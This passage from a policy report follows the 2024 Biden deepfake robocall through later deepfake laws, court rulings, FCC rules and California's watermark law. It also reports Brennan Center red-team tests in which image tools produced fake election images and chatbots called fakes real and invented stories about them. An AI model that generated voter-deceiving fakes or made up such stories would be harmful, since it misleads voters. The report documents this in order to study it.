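The harder question is whether the script contained the right kind of false statement. The voice told people to "save your vote for the November election". The FCC and the state's prosecutors roughly understood this to mean that voting in January uses up the vote. If it does mean that, it is a false claim about eligibility to vote in November.

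Kramer's lawyers could argue that the script never says this outright. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday" can be read as an opinion about which election matters, and the claim that voting on Tuesday would help Republicans can also be read as an opinion. Courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly, especially laws that restrict political speech. A prosecutor would probably have a reasonable but uncertain case based on "save your vote".

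This part of the bill covers false information about voting, so using a cloned voice to deceive people about who is speaking would not be enough to violate it. If the fake Biden had said only that the primary was pointless and that supporters should stay home, the call would probably have fallen outside this part. Recent versions of the bill also forbid intentionally hindering or preventing someone from voting. A prosecutor might try that provision instead, but would have to persuade a court that talking someone out of voting counts as hindering them.

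## What Norden has proposed since, and what has become law, 2024 to 2026

### State deepfake laws after the robocall

In November 2023, Norden found four states with laws on deceptive media in elections. His analysis for the Brennan Center counted 19 by the end of July 2024, and 26 more states had considered bills. NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes* combined his analysis with the network's own review of the statutes. Most of the laws were so broad that they would face tough court challenges. A few left people plenty of ways to deceive voters because they were so narrow.

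Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers a wide range of misleading deepfakes. Norden thought that people sued under laws this broad would have a good chance of winning on First Amendment grounds.

Many of the narrower laws only let a candidate sue a political opponent over an unlabelled deepfake in an ad, and often only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. If someone posted a fake video of violence at a polling place to keep people at home, no candidate could sue, because none appears in the video. Some laws also require proof of "actual malice", meaning the person knew the content was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is much easier to prove against a rival campaign than against a prankster.

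New Hampshire was one of the states that passed laws on political deepfakes in 2024. Political ads that run there within 90 days of an election must now disclose AI-generated content, and candidates or election officials shown in a deceptive deepfake can sue, according to NHPR's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads*. NBC News also reported that knowingly distributing an undisclosed deepfake to harm someone's reputation in a political campaign is a felony, and thought the new law would have covered Steve Kramer's call.

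That is plausible but not certain. Kramer's call went out two days before the primary and had no disclosure. But he was trying to affect turnout, and a prosecutor would have to show that he also meant to harm Biden's reputation. The voters who got the call could not have sued under the disclosure law as NHPR describes it. Biden might have been able to, but Kramer's lawyers argued at his trial that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in that primary, and they could have made the same argument against a lawsuit by Biden.

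By 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland, who expect some of those laws to fail in practice or in court.

### How courts have ruled on them

Angela Brennan, the Democratic state representative who introduced New Hampshire's disclosure law, told NHPR that the law does not limit the creator's speech and only tells voters that what they are seeing is not real. Critics reply that a compulsory label also restricts speech, especially satire, because a joke may not work if it has to carry a label.

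A dispute in California tested this in July 2024, when Elon Musk shared a video on X in which a fake Kamala Harris misstated her own positions. The creator had labelled the video a parody, but Musk shared it without the label. Norden told NBC News that Musk was unlikely to have broken any state law, partly because the video was not part of an official campaign and partly because such laws almost always exempt parody.

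California then passed a law that would have required a disclaimer on the video. Federal judge John Mendez blocked the law that autumn and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to label or remove election deepfakes, because he found that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

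Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) wrote about the case after the first ruling, in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*. They thought the California law was too broad and that an exemption for satire might have been appropriate, but they still expected courts to allow labels much more readily than bans. That is probably right in general, but the California law failed in court even though it included disclosure rules.

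The rulings matter less for a call like Kramer's because he presented the recording to voters as real and could not easily have called it parody. A narrow ban on fakes meant to stop people from voting would raise a different constitutional question, which the California cases did not settle.

### The 2025 Agenda

Norden and four co-authors wrote the *Agenda*, which the Brennan Center published in February 2025. It asked whether people had exaggerated the fears and promises about AI in the 2024 election, and answered "Yes and no." Foreign governments had used AI to fill copycat news sites, campaigns had imitated politicians, and activists had used an AI tool to challenge voters' registrations. But the worst scenarios had not happened, and the *Agenda* said it would be a stretch to claim that AI had transformed the election.

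The fact-checking site PolitiFact likewise concluded that 2024 was not the AI election. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* describes the effects as far smaller than people had feared. These findings count against Norden and Harris's March 2024 prediction of a first American "AI election".

The robocall appears in the *Agenda* as a "prime example" of why governments need to regulate AI-assisted voter suppression. Panditharatne and colleagues made three proposals about political robocalls:

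- Congress should end the exemption that lets political groups make robocalls to landlines without consent. People over 65 use landlines more than others do, and the authors considered them especially vulnerable to this kind of deception.
- The FCC should finish a rule it proposed in August 2024. Callers would have to tell people, when asking for consent to robocalls, that they are also agreeing to AI-generated content.
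- The FCC should confirm that the rule covers political calls to mobile phones as well as commercial ones.

Political callers often infer consent when someone gives a campaign their number, a weakness the consent rule is meant to fix. A person who signed up for a candidate's updates probably did not expect a synthetic voice.

Neither change would have stopped Kramer, who asked nobody for consent and hid his identity. Ending the landline exemption would have simplified the civil case against him and the calling companies, because the companies could not have used the exemption as a defence.

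### A ban that might have missed the Biden call

The five authors also proposed a ban on certain deepfakes in the 60 days before an election. It would apply to anyone who knowingly distributes altered or AI-made images, audio or video with the intent to stop or discourage someone from voting, if the content falsely shows one of the following:

- damage to voting machines, ballots, drop boxes or other equipment, or obstacles to using them
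- an emergency or physical obstacle at a polling place
- an election worker preventing or hindering someone from voting

Voters could sue, and attorneys general would have to correct the false information if election officials had not managed to do so.

The fake Biden message fits none of these categories. It imitated a politician urging people to stay away from a primary, and mentioned no broken machines, blocked polling places or obstructive officials. The authors may have expected the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, which they also wanted Congress to pass, to cover calls like this one, but it is uncertain whether Kramer's script would have violated it. Adding a category for fake messages in which candidates or officials tell people not to vote would close the gap.

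### Making AI developers liable

The *Agenda* went further than Norden's earlier demand for watermarks by adding a right to sue the companies that build AI tools.

Panditharatne and colleagues noted that nearly all deepfake laws apply to the person who makes or spreads a fake, not the company whose tool produced it. Suing the company for negligence is difficult because it is unclear how much care a developer owes to voters it has no dealings with. They proposed that developers have a legal duty to take care to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to elections. Voters and attorneys general could then seek court orders and civil penalties if, for example, a tool caused the spread of content likely to disenfranchise people. They also suggested that Congress consider clarifying that Section 230 does not protect generative AI companies.

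Under such a law, a voter could have tried to sue ElevenLabs, whose software Paul Carpenter used to make the recording. The main issues would have been whether the company could have foreseen that someone would clone the president's voice to discourage voting and whether it had taken reasonable steps to prevent that. It would have been a fairly good test case, since the voice belonged to one of the best-known people in the world and Carpenter made the recording three days before a primary.

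A separate proposal would extend bans on lying about voting procedures to developers who design a tool to suppress votes, even if they did not know that a particular output was false. Nothing suggests that ElevenLabs had that intention, so the proposal would not have affected the company.

### What Congress and the FCC have done

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by December 2026. When the *Agenda* came out, the Deceptive Practices Act had been waiting for a vote since 2021. In 2026, The American Prospect called the chances of effective federal action "dim" because the Trump administration opposed regulating AI.

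The administration has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Because the states have passed nearly all the rules on election deepfakes, a successful federal challenge could undo much of what Norden has supported.

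The FCC has not finished its August 2024 rule, and the landline exemption remains. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without prior consent, including calls with AI-generated voices. Its president argued that political speech deserves the same treatment as calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

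The FCC asked for public comments in September. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, a statement for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) warned that approval could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices. Senator Chuck Schumer similarly objected that campaigns could use their opponents' voices. FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez said the change "would bring chaos so close to Election Day." According to Token Runner, an agency spokesperson told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on the petition.

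The consent requirement for mobile phones was therefore still in force at the midterms. But if the FCC granted the petition later, mobile users would be in much the same position as people with landlines.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California has gone furthest toward what Norden and Harris wanted from AI companies. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and in force since August 2, 2026, was the first law in the country to require watermarks in AI-generated images, audio and video. Companies must also give the public free tools for detecting content made by their systems.

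The original law applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. On September 30, 2026, California removed that threshold, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Amendments passed in 2025 had added requirements for large platforms and for sites that host AI models. The rules for hosting sites partly address the problem of openly released models, for which Norden and Harris had offered no solution.

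In March 2024, no American law required AI developers to mark what their tools produce, but now at least one does. A voice-cloning website that Californians can use would now have to comply. Carpenter was in New Orleans, so the law would have affected his recording only if the company marked its output for customers everywhere.

The law also lets companies use marks that only their own detectors can read. In an August interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Norden called for a common standard, or at least tools that can read marks from different companies.

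### The Brennan Center's tests of AI tools

Norden and six co-authors published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* in August 2026. The Brennan Center team ran the three-part study between February and August.

They first gave six chatbots false claims about elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, while posing as people sympathetic to those claims. To make these personas realistic, they drew on the biographies and social media posts of election deniers. Every chatbot disputed every false claim, even after repeated questioning.

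Norden told Hendrix this surprised him, because he had expected the chatbots to end up agreeing with their users. They often praised a user's patriotism and still presented the facts. But they were much less reliable on details. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

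Most of the claims in the study were old and had many published rebuttals, so the result may not apply to new claims. Norden answered that election conspiracy theories tend to repeat the same few themes. A chatbot could probably have told New Hampshire voters that voting in a primary does not use up their vote in November, since that is a basic rule, but it would have been much harder to tell them whether Biden had recorded the message.

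In the second part, the researchers asked AI tools to produce deceptive election images, video and audio. Every tool they tested made convincing fakes, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The fakes included one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and one of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

The team then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked if they were authentic. Most chatbots got this wrong, even with images they had made. Norden said some described AI-generated images as real photographs and invented stories about them.

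The researchers repeated parts of the work after California's law took effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots were not looking for the labels the law requires. The labels do little for people who ask those chatbots about a picture. Gemini was the exception in the tests Norden described in August. It read the file data, did better than before, and told users to check other sources too.

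For *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the spring tests on six image generators in October and found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT now responded to the election fraud requests with cartoons instead of realistic fakes. But Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

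These tests measured what the tools would generate, not whether anyone was misled, and the published examples are mostly images. The tests are better evidence about company safeguards than about the danger to voters. They do support Norden's distrust of voluntary promises, since protections disappeared between April and October without any company breaking a law.

Norden also complained to Hendrix that the website for the accord technology companies signed in Munich in 2024 seemed to be gone, and that he knew of no recent reporting on whether the companies had kept their promises. Senator Mark Warner had also concluded that voluntary promises were no longer enough when he wrote to AI and social media companies before the midterms, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*.

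In September, Norden and Harris (2026) used tests of six AI models to argue in *The Second AI Election* that the models' election safeguards were easy to get around. They also recommended steps for companies, lawmakers and civil society to take before November.

By then, Norden was focused less on calls like Kramer's. He did not mention the robocall in the Hendrix interview or in *Testimony of Lawrence Norden* (2026), his June statement to a Senate forum on election security. He spent most of that statement on the Trump administration's actions, including cuts to federal election security support. He commented briefly on AI, saying that people could now easily make convincing disinformation and that few organisations were still monitoring it.

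### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

No AI voice call comparable to the New Hampshire one has come to light from the midterms. A few may have gone unnoticed, because phone calls leave less of a public trace than videos. The deepfakes that attracted attention were mostly videos, and some came openly from political organisations.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, ran a deepfake ad of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. A spokesperson defended the ad by saying it used Talarico's own words. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that in Georgia, the campaign of Republican Representative Mike Collins made a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff appearing to describe one of his own votes. Labelling laws suit ads like these reasonably well because the sponsor is known.

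They are much less useful against anonymous or foreign fakes. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims. Texas bans such videos shortly before an election, but its prosecutors have little chance of reaching someone in Russia.

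Powers Gardner and Cleland write that election officials have also become more worried about fake evidence of fraud than about fakes of candidates. They cite a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that people used AI during California's June primary to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. Weiner and Norden had warned about such fakes in December 2023, and the *Agenda* asked lawmakers to consider narrow bans on them.
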